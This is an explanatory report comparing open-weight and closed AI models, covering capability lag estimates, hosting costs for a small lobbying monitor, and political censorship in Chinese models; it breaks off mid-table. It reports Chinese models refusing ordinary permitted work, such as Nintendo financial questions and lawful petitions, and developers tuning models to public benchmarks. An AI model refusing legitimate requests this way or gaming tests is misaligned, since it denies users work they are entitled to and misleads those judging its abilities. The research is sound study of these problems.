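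## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model the public could use, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. US government tests that include unpublished questions have found lags of six to eight months. The gap is close to nothing for designing web pages and very wide for finding facts in long documents, so a group that replaced a hosted model with a downloaded one would notice the change only in some jobs.

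### Measuring the lag

The usual method is to find the first day a closed model scored as high as a given open model. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied it to releases since May 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index of general capability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Counted to 3 December instead, the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

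Several well-known open models were two to six months behind at launch. Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95 and Amazon Ergo by 175.

Open models' lag is smallest when a new best open model launches, then grows by a day every day until a better one appears. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore averages the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly better. The average lag was four months when Epoch AI counted the open model as matching the closed one if the difference could plausibly have been chance. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average rose to six months.

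All these figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, which is easier to work out than how long open models will need to match today's best closed ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both in July. Kimi K3 was then about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, but trends suggested that Chinese models would need nine to eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

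### Why one model can have several lags

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best closed models. DeepSeek's published results put the lag at only about two months, but its technical paper estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

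| Open-weight model | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months, on DeepSeek's chosen tests | 8 months, on CAISI's tests |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months, on the Artificial Analysis index | 6 months, on CAISI's tests |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months, on the Artificial Analysis index | 4.4 to 5.3 months, on Epoch AI's index |

One cause is that developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 noticed that none of the 35 tested long documents and few tested mathematics. CAISI, by contrast, chose its tests before it saw any results.

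Developers can also tune a model to public benchmarks. Open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks heavier tuning to the public ones is a plausible reason. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

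The mix of tests affects the measured gap even when nobody has tuned a model for them. When scaling01 wrote, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. That makes the index a fair guide to everyday usefulness but a poorer one to general ability. The latest version of the index also consists mainly of English text (Raschka, 2026), so a fact-checker working in Arabic or Polish can't assume that the same lag applies.

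In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark is useful only for models of its own period. People design it to separate the models available at the time, then switch to new tests once developers have improved their models so much that nearly all of them score close to full marks. A test from 2023 can't separate today's models, and one written today gives nearly all the models of 2023 a low score. Artificial Analysis therefore keeps replacing its tests, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't.

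Raschka's lag figures use a different scale, the Progress Index, to get round this. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, a method from exam marking that works out how hard each question is and how able each candidate is at the same time. CAISI uses a simple version:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI rates models' ability in points, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. The formula gives each model a single level of ability, so it doesn't show differences between skills.

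No public index covers models that companies keep to themselves, so the measured gap can be too small. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, but selected partners had used Mythos Preview since 7 April. On Epoch AI's scale, Fable 5 scored 160, and scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview at 161. Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December, counting from Fable 5's release. The lag would be about 240 days counting from 7 April, and more than 280 counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's employees got Mythos Preview. If closed companies stop releasing new models for a while, open ones will seem to catch up even if the companies are still improving their models in private.

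### Where the gap is smallest and largest

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how uneven the gap is. The last column gives the best score among three closed models, including Mythos Preview.

| Task | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 99% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 75% | 90% |
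| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42% | 80% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39% | 71% |
| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21% | 57% |

The near-tie in mathematics is weaker evidence than it looks, because a test on which every model scores almost 100% can't reveal a gap. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so their paying customers might get less help with the hacking tasks than these scores suggest.

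Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also compares models on skills closer to office work. Developers who compared web pages without knowing which model had built them ranked Kimi K3 first in July. On a test of command-line tasks, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. Model developers ran many of the tests in this comparison themselves, so the narrow gaps warrant some caution.

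Closed models had a clearer lead in professional work such as reports and analysis, where Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3. A lead of that size means graders would prefer Fable 5's work in about 63% of comparisons.

The gap was widest on long documents. When asked to find several facts in a million tokens of text (several books' worth), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. This need not affect the lobbying monitor, whose filings average about 1,000 tokens. It would matter to a newsroom that wanted to load a leaked archive into a model all at once. The newsroom could split the archive into short pieces and search those, but it might then miss a connection between two documents far apart in the archive.

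Recent estimates of the lag in cybersecurity range from four to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare, but it also holds back a watchdog that wants to check a government website for leaks with an open-weight model.

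Epoch AI also found that open-weight models lagged by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag was substantial.

### What four months means in task length

A lag in months doesn't show how much less an open model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a more concrete measure, called the time horizon. METR, a research organisation, times human experts on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of finishing. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, though the agent usually works much faster.

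Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models lag by 4.4 months. The lag converts into a ratio of task lengths if closed models' horizons double at a steady rate:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time of closed models)

If closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, a lag of 4.4 months makes them about 1.74 times as long as open models' horizons (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model released at the same time would have a horizon of about seven hours. If closed models doubled every 3.9 months instead, the same lag would mean a ratio of about 2.2, and the open model's horizon would be about five and a half hours. The faster closed models improve, the larger the gap in horizon for each month of lag. Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the lag had shrunk but "the months are denser now".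 He guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind.

Epoch AI's index suggests an even larger ratio. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, though that conversion may have changed since. At that rate, the average gap of eight points between open and closed models in early 2026 would be 1.6 doublings, which means the closed models' horizon would be about three times as long.

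A model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, and it will fail at many shorter tasks and succeed at some longer ones. Mozilla therefore oversimplified its finding when it said that either kind of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve. The ratio also has little to do with sorting lobbying reports. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so by this measure reading 20,000 filings is a very short task done 20,000 times.

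### Will the gap close?

Mozilla gives open models a shorter doubling time than closed ones, 3.9 months against 5.5. If both rates continued for a year, the ratio between them would change by:

2^(12 ÷ 3.9 − 12 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.86

Since the open models are the faster group, the ratio would shrink from 1.74 to about 0.94 over a year. Open models would catch up after about 11 months and then take the lead. If the rates were swapped, the ratio would instead grow by a factor of 1.86 each year.

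Past lags give little support to either forecast. At Mozilla's rates, open models cover 1.41 months of closed progress each calendar month (5.5 ÷ 3.9), so the lag falls by almost five months a year. A lag of 4.4 months today would have been more than nine months a year ago and about 14 two years ago. But Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, and Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, slightly less than in early 2026. These measures differ from METR's, so they can't refute the forecast outright, but they should have shown a fall that large.

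The two rates may also be unreliable. METR's log of updates up to May 2026 lists only a handful of open-weight models, the latest being Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, so Mozilla based its open-weight trend on a few fairly old results. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which the best closed models were already approaching. The doubling time also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made progress look faster.

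The record better fits the simpler assumption that open and closed models double at the same rate. In July, scaling01 put the doubling time for AI models at about four months. If that is right for closed models, it almost equals Mozilla's figure for open ones. At equal doubling rates, the two groups stay the same number of months apart, and the ratio between them stays at about 2.1, but the absolute difference grows. If an open model can handle five-hour tasks when the best closed one handles ten-hour tasks, the gap is five hours. It grows to ten hours after both have doubled once, and to 20 hours after both have doubled twice.

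Linear extrapolation has already misled people about this gap. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on that date. Raschka measured the gap that same day on Artificial Analysis's other index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

Cloutier and colleagues describe progress as a series of cycles rather than the linear trend Doubleword described. A closed company jumps ahead with a new technique, such as training models to reason before answering, and other developers work out how it did this and catch up. They found that open models caught up in half the time in each new cycle compared with the one before. But they measured the time taken to match the first closed model of each cycle. Closed companies keep improving their models in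 the meantime, so open models can copy new techniques faster and still remain just as far behind the best closed model.

### Are open models still better value?

A group on a small budget may care more about the best model it can afford than the best model overall. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier*, by the software company Village (2026), reported that an open-weight model was the best model available at 41% of budgets in June 2026 and at 3% in October.

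Village found the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets per task, ranging from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost. It spaced the budgets by equal ratios, so the step from one cent to two counts as much as the step from one dollar to two. On that scale, 41% covers roughly a tenfold range of prices, and 3% covers about a 1.2-fold range. The company attributes the fall from 41% to 3% mainly to two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

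Other sources also suggest that open-weight models often cost less than closed models of similar ability. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. After DeepSeek V4 Flash was updated at the end of July, Willison thought it might be the best value of any model. Models of similar ability cost about ten times as much at the time.

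The October figure depends on Village's own estimates of capability and cost, in an article that also advertises its software. A fall is plausible, since DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, according to Mozilla. But the exact number depends heavily on which budgets are included. When Village widened the range to run from 0.3% of GPT-5's cost to ten times that cost, the open share in October rose from 3% to 16%. The share has also changed sharply before, rising from 7% in mid-2025 to 52% three months later. The October figure is already out of date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo have since come out and Google has doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon.

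Village's question is also the wrong one for much civic work. Village counts only the most capable model at each budget, which leaves out an open model that is very slightly weaker than a closed one at the same price. For a threshold task such as sorting filings, a group wants the cheapest model that passes its test. Even in October, open models were the most capable option at most of the very lowest prices.

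At DeepSeek V4 Flash's July prices of $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written, processing the lobbying monitor's 20,000 filings would cost about $4 a quarter, compared with $160 with Gemini 4 Carbon. If the output price rose 4.6 times and the input price stayed the same, the bill would still be under $8. The three owners would save more than $150 a quarter, provided the cheaper model did well enough on the 200 filings they had labelled by hand.

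## Can a small organisation run a capable open model itself?

A small organisation can run a capable open model itself for most of its work. A model that fits on one graphics card can sort and summarise lobbying reports. The best open-weight model needs about a hundred times as much memory and is about three months behind the best closed one. For the lobbying monitor, owning a machine would cost more than three times as much as using a hosted model, mostly because of staff time. Confidentiality and guaranteed continued access to the model are better reasons to run one locally than saving money.

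### How much memory a model needs

To run a model, a computer has to load its weights into memory, preferably the fast memory of a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI calculations. The amount depends on the number of weights, also called parameters, and on how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Sixteen bits (two bytes) is a common standard, but many people compress models to 4 bits.

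| Model size | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

Real files are usually somewhat larger, because some of the weights stay at a higher precision. Local AI Master puts the 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, at about 520 GB. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with the same number of parameters, took up 658 GB. Willison noted in November 2025 that a developer had run it on two desktop Macs with 512 GB of memory each, generating about 15 tokens a second.

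Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion at a time. This makes it faster but saves no memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and the amount varies widely between designs. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* lists 52 kibibytes per token for Meta's Muse Glimmer and 840 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model of about the same size. A 1,000-token filing would need about 0.05 GB with Muse Glimmer and almost 0.9 GB with Gemma. After loading the compressed weights, a 32 GB graphics card could work on about 300 such filings at once with Muse Glimmer, but fewer than 20 with Gemma.

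### What compression loses

Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and 4 bits only 16, so compressing a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 makes many slightly different weights identical. *Running open LLM models* (2025), by mySociety, a British charity that runs civic websites, explains why this does less damage than one might expect. Training needs fine precision because it changes the weights in tiny steps, but a finished model depends more on its general structure.

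Moonshot avoided most of the problem with Kimi K2 Thinking by training the model to work at 4 bits. With other models, it is hard to know how much compression will reduce performance on a particular task, because published scores usually come from the uncompressed version. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, for example, ranks models that fit on a laptop when compressed, sometimes to about 2 bits for part of the model, but uses the scores of the full versions. The lobbying monitor's owners should therefore test the exact file they plan to use on their 200 hand-labelled filings.

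### From a laptop to a server

The table shows a strong model for each kind of machine. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Raschka used to measure open models' lag. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with a score of 341, slightly above the 337 that Raschka reported.

| Set-up | Model | Memory at 4 bits | Approximate cost | Score |
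|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 2 GB | Nothing extra | 242 |
| One 32 GB graphics card | Qwen3.8 27B | 14 GB | $5,000 for the card | 303 |
| Laptop with 128 GB of memory | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90 GB | Several thousand dollars | 320 |
| Server with eight 80 GB processors | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 500 GB | $22 an hour to rent | 321 |
| Cloud host | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB | $1.54 per million tokens | 341 |

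The host's price is an average that assumes most of the tokens are repeated text, which costs less. For scale, the 14-point gap between the scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo equals about three months of progress by closed models, based on Raschka's dates.

K2 Horizon leads Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* and would run on almost any recent laptop. Qwen3.8 27B ranks second in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, three points behind Nanbeige4.3-33B, which no hosting provider was offering.

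The server would use eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour for each one in mid-October, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. Most charities could not afford to buy the processors. A commenter in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a forum discussion, guessed that 16 H100s would cost $500,000 to $700,000. Even 16 would not have enough memory to run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

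In September, Mozilla reported that running a model on one server meant scoring ten points below the top, and running one on a single graphics processor meant scoring 23 below. Mozilla used a different index from the one in the table, so the points aren't directly comparable, but the pattern is similar. In the table, the model for one server is 20 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model for one graphics processor is 38 behind.

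The large laptop is an exception to this pattern, because its model scores almost the same as the server's with less than a fifth of the memory. Laptops like this let the graphics processor share the main memory, which is larger than a graphics card's but slower. Hugging Face counted a model as usable at five tokens a second. At that speed, the monitor's 20,000 quarterly answers would take more than nine days to write. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next should be faster, because it uses only 6 billion of its 180 billion parameters at a time.

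Small models have also improved quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in August that Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, effectively matched Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from January. Muse Glimmer scored 35 on the company's Intelligence Index at the time. It scores only 6 on the current version, half the median for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*. A small model that matches a much larger one on one set of tests may still do poorly on harder work.

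### What it would cost the lobbying monitor

The monitor processes 80,000 filings a year, reading 80 million tokens and writing 16 million. This costs $640 with Gemini 4 Carbon. It would cost $480 with Kimi K3, at the $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens that most hosts were charging in July, and about $43 with Muse Glimmer, at its current prices of $0.30 and $1.20.

The owners could instead rent a processor by the hour and load a model themselves. According to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, a processor with 96 GB of memory typically cost $1.46 an hour in mid-November. It could hold Qwen3.8 27B uncompressed. At 50 tokens a second, writing a quarter's answers would take 22 hours. Allowing 30 hours a quarter for all the work, the yearly bill would be about $175, but it would be almost $12,800 if someone left the processor on all year.

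The owners might pay $7,000 for their own machine, including $5,000 for an RTX 5090 graphics card. If they used it for four years, it would cost $1,750 a year before electricity, which would add little at 120 hours of use.

Staff time changes the comparison. The table is based on the assumptions that an hour of staff time costs $40 and that maintaining and testing a tool takes 20 hours a year if the model is billed by the token, 60 if it runs on a rented processor and 80 if it runs on an owned machine.

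| Option | Computing | Staff time | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $640 | $800 | $1,440 |
| Kimi K3 from a host | $480 | $800 | $1,280 |
| Muse Glimmer from a host | $43 | $800 | $843 |
| Qwen3.8 27B on a rented processor | $175 | $2,400 | $2,575 |
| Qwen3.8 27B on an owned machine | $1,750 | $3,200 | $4,950 |

The hours are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. Even a free machine could save only the $640 that Carbon costs, which would pay for 16 hours of work. If the machine needed more than about 20 extra minutes of work a week, the organisation would lose money.

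Hardware is also getting more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards cost 35% more than three months earlier, based on the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries. *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump* (Khullar, 2026) linked an earlier increase in South Korea to higher prices for memory chips and chip manufacturing. The RTX 5090 price used here comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Another 35% rise would add about $440 a year to the cost of owning one.

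Owning a machine makes more sense for a group that processes text all day. Processing Full Fact's third of a million sentences each weekday would cost about $87,000 a year with Carbon, or $6,200 with Muse Glimmer run by a hosting company. Its own machine, if it could keep up, might save the charity a few thousand dollars more, provided it already employed someone to look after it. Large companies save far more. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* says the payments company Stripe, which makes 50 million requests a day, cut its computing costs for running models by 73% after moving to open models.

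### Why many open models never reach users

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. More of them used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had put them into production, meaning a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models* attributes the gap to the burden of "owning the stack", which the provider carries when a model is hosted.

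Small organisations may not face the same gap between open and closed models. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at those with more than 1,000. For open models it stayed between 53% and 57% at every size, so the two kinds did about equally well at small businesses. SlashData infers that money and expertise can't be the main barrier to getting open models into production, since large companies have plenty of both. Another possible reason for the gap at large companies is that closed providers sell their models with security certifications, which matter most to companies of that size.

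Users of open models most often named these obstacles:

| Obstacle | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| High computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or legal compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialist support | 22% |

Only 17% said that the model wasn't good enough. People who had given up on open models were no more likely than current users to complain of cost or compliance, but they were more likely to mention the practical work of running a model. Mozilla promotes open-source software, but these results are not flattering to it. The respondents were developers, so a charity without a developer would probably find the work harder.

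### What small groups have managed

mySociety had somebody who could do that work. It ran OLMo 2, a fully open model with 7 billion parameters, on a laptop to describe groups of similar survey responses. The compressed version only just fitted on the laptop's graphics processor, and installing the software was not straightforward. Compared with mySociety's earlier projects using OpenAI's API, the process was slower and "more fiddly", and the instructions had to be more detailed. Still, the results were useful. The charity also uses a version of Meta's Llama, with further training, to flag immigration correspondence on its freedom-of-information site.

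The German groups that monitor the far right had much less technical expertise and computing power. Only three of the 15 people whom Steffen and Mihaljević interviewed had any technical education, and some said that large datasets crashed their computers. A few had experimented with Whisper, a downloadable model that transcribes speech. Transcription is a good first use of a local model at such a group, because almost all the interviewees wanted it and a person can check the text against the recording.

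### Renting an open model

A group can avoid most of the technical work by paying a host to run an open model. The host can still raise its price, change its rules or close, just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. But another company can offer the same open weights, whereas it would need OpenAI's permission to offer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven hosts were offering Kimi K3 within hours of its release in July. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, so the competition protected customers from losing the model but hadn't yet made it cheaper. Moonshot also kept some control over the hosts, because its licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months to make a separate agreement with it.

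The number of hosts varies greatly between models. Artificial Analysis lists more than 15 offers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only Tencent for Tencent Hy4 and only Alibaba Cloud for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A customer who lost access to Hy4 through Tencent would have to rent a server, for about $22 an hour, and load the model onto it.

mySociety had to do something similar with OLMo 2, because no host sold it by the token. It rented a private server for about $0.80 an hour, which could switch itself off after 15 minutes without work. An hour a day would cost about $290 a year and continuous use about $7,000. The charity used this server only for public data, to judge whether links from parliamentary debates to Wikipedia were appropriate. It wrote its program so that it could later move the work to another model or its own machine without rebuilding the rest.

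An organisation that changes hosts still needs to test the model again. DeepSeek-R1 answered sensitive questions differently on DeepSeek's service than on Amazon's, and hosts may compress a model to different degrees.

### Keeping documents in the building

mySociety ran its survey analysis on a laptop for privacy. It had asked people not to include personal information, but enough of them did that it treated every response as confidential. Steffen and Mihaljević took the same precaution when they used Whisper on their own equipment to transcribe interviews with people whom the far right might target.

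A newsroom with a leaked document gains more from a local model, because no provider holds a copy. But a court can still order the newsroom to hand the document over, and the police can seize the laptop, so reporters still have to encrypt the files and delete what they don't need.

A compromise is to rent from a host that can't read its customers' text. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights newsletter* describes Tinfoil, a company that runs Kimi K3 inside hardware enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor. Tinfoil says customers' messages stay encrypted until they reach the enclave, so even its staff can't read them. This gives a dissident access to a model far too large for a laptop. The Foundation warns that the protection depends on the enclave's security and isn't equivalent to using one's own device.

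### Tanks and muskets

George Orwell thought that complex, expensive weapons such as tanks favoured despots, while muskets and rifles favoured ordinary people. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*. He first saw ChatGPT as a tank, but came to hope that small models on people's own computers would be more like muskets. Companies then couldn't cut off, censor or spy on users, and reporters could search huge collections of government records.

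*What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (Stanley, 2025) names four developments that would help local models: a plateau in the best models, more efficient small ones, demand for specialised models, and concern about privacy. Closed models keep improving, so the plateau hasn't come. Small models have become more efficient, as Stanley hoped. The best open model that fitted on a 128 GB laptop scored 10 on Hugging Face's measure in May 2024 and 33 in October 2025. Full Fact's classifier shows that a specialised model can replace a large one for a narrow job, and mySociety's survey shows the demand for privacy.

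Stanley's own example of email is the best argument against his hope. Anyone can run an email server, but most people use Gmail because it is easier. Small models also depend on the large models they are derived from, which few organisations can afford to train. Anyone who wants a better small model next year therefore needs a company or public body to train and release one.

The option to self-host matters even if few people use it. Stanley calls the ability to run one's own email server an "escape valve". The lobbying monitor's owners could have a similar fallback for very little money by downloading Qwen3.8 27B, testing it on their 200 filings and keeping the file. If their provider closed their account, they could rent a processor for $1.46 an hour and run the model they had already tested.

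## Can independent tools rely on Chinese open-weight models?

Independent tools can rely on Chinese open-weight models for most of their work, provided they run the weights themselves or rent them from a host outside China. The models are a poor choice for reporting on China or helping people organise there, and editing out their refusals removes only part of their slant. No company can switch off a copy that a group has saved, but the group can't control what values the developer trained into it or whether the developer releases a better one.

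### What the adoption figures count

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A derivative is a model made by altering another, usually through further training. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, found that 39% of the new fine-tuned models on the site in the first half of 2025 started from Qwen. One small version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had more than 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025.

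OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Mozilla reports that seven of its ten most-used models in August 2026, measured by tokens, were Chinese open-weight models.

None of these figures counts civic tools. Automated programs may download the same file repeatedly, and a newsroom may use one download for years. Many derivatives are probably abandoned experiments. OpenRouter's ranking leaves out everyone who runs a model at home or buys directly from OpenAI or Google. Downloads also understate the use of very large models, which few people can run. Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek-R1, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

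Some independent tools depend on Chinese open-weight models. The fact-checker ClaimCheck runs on Qwen3-4B, and start-ups in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria have built chatbots on Chinese models. It is hard to know how many tools do this because the licences often let developers build on a model without naming it.

### A Chinese service or a downloaded file

Much of the alarm about DeepSeek concerns its app. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) said that the app sends users' data to China. The downloaded weights don't do this when a group runs them on its own computer. If the group rents the same weights from an American or European host, users' data leaves the group's computer but goes to that host instead of to DeepSeek.

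| | Developer's own service | Host outside China | Own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the text | The Chinese developer | The host | Nobody else |
| Filters around the model | The developer's | The host's, if it has any | None, unless the group adds them |
| Who can end access | The developer, or a government that orders it to | The host, or a government that orders it to | Nobody remotely |

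Filters on a developer's service can interrupt ordinary work. DeepSeek's API returns the error message "Content Exists Risk" for some prompts on sensitive subjects, according to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company documents. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions on Moonshot's own service but none when the researchers reached it through an intermediary. Six of the 20 were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

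The benchmark recorded only 18 such refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese providers, or 0.08%. At that rate, a model would refuse about 15 of the lobbying monitor's 20,000 quarterly filings. A short program could detect the refusals and send those filings to another model.

### Political slant in the answers

China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines national unity. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan 60%, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, which suggests that it is due more to censorship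 than to weak technology. But the study can't prove that the rules caused the gap.

False answers are harder to notice than refusals. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, studied requests closer to what civic groups need. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, so the same petition might be set in Beijing, Washington or an invented town. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those set in invented places. Kimi wrote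 an organising plan for a petition in a Canadian city, then declined to help with the same petition in China.

The models refused 60% of requests to mobilise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of these mobilisation requests even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors have tolerated some criticism but removed posts that could bring crowds together.

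Four American models refused none of the requests set abroad but 23% of those set in China. Switching to a Western model would therefore help a Chinese dissident a great deal, though it would still refuse some requests. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between the Chinese models' refusal rates for requests set in China and those set abroad fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often deflected instead of refusing, for example by recommending official channels. A watchdog that counts only outright refusals would miss these deflections.

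Chinese models also differ from one another. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts in English. Some posts were about uncontroversial facts, and others about well-documented facts that embarrass Beijing, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. The table shows how often each model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
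|---|---|---|
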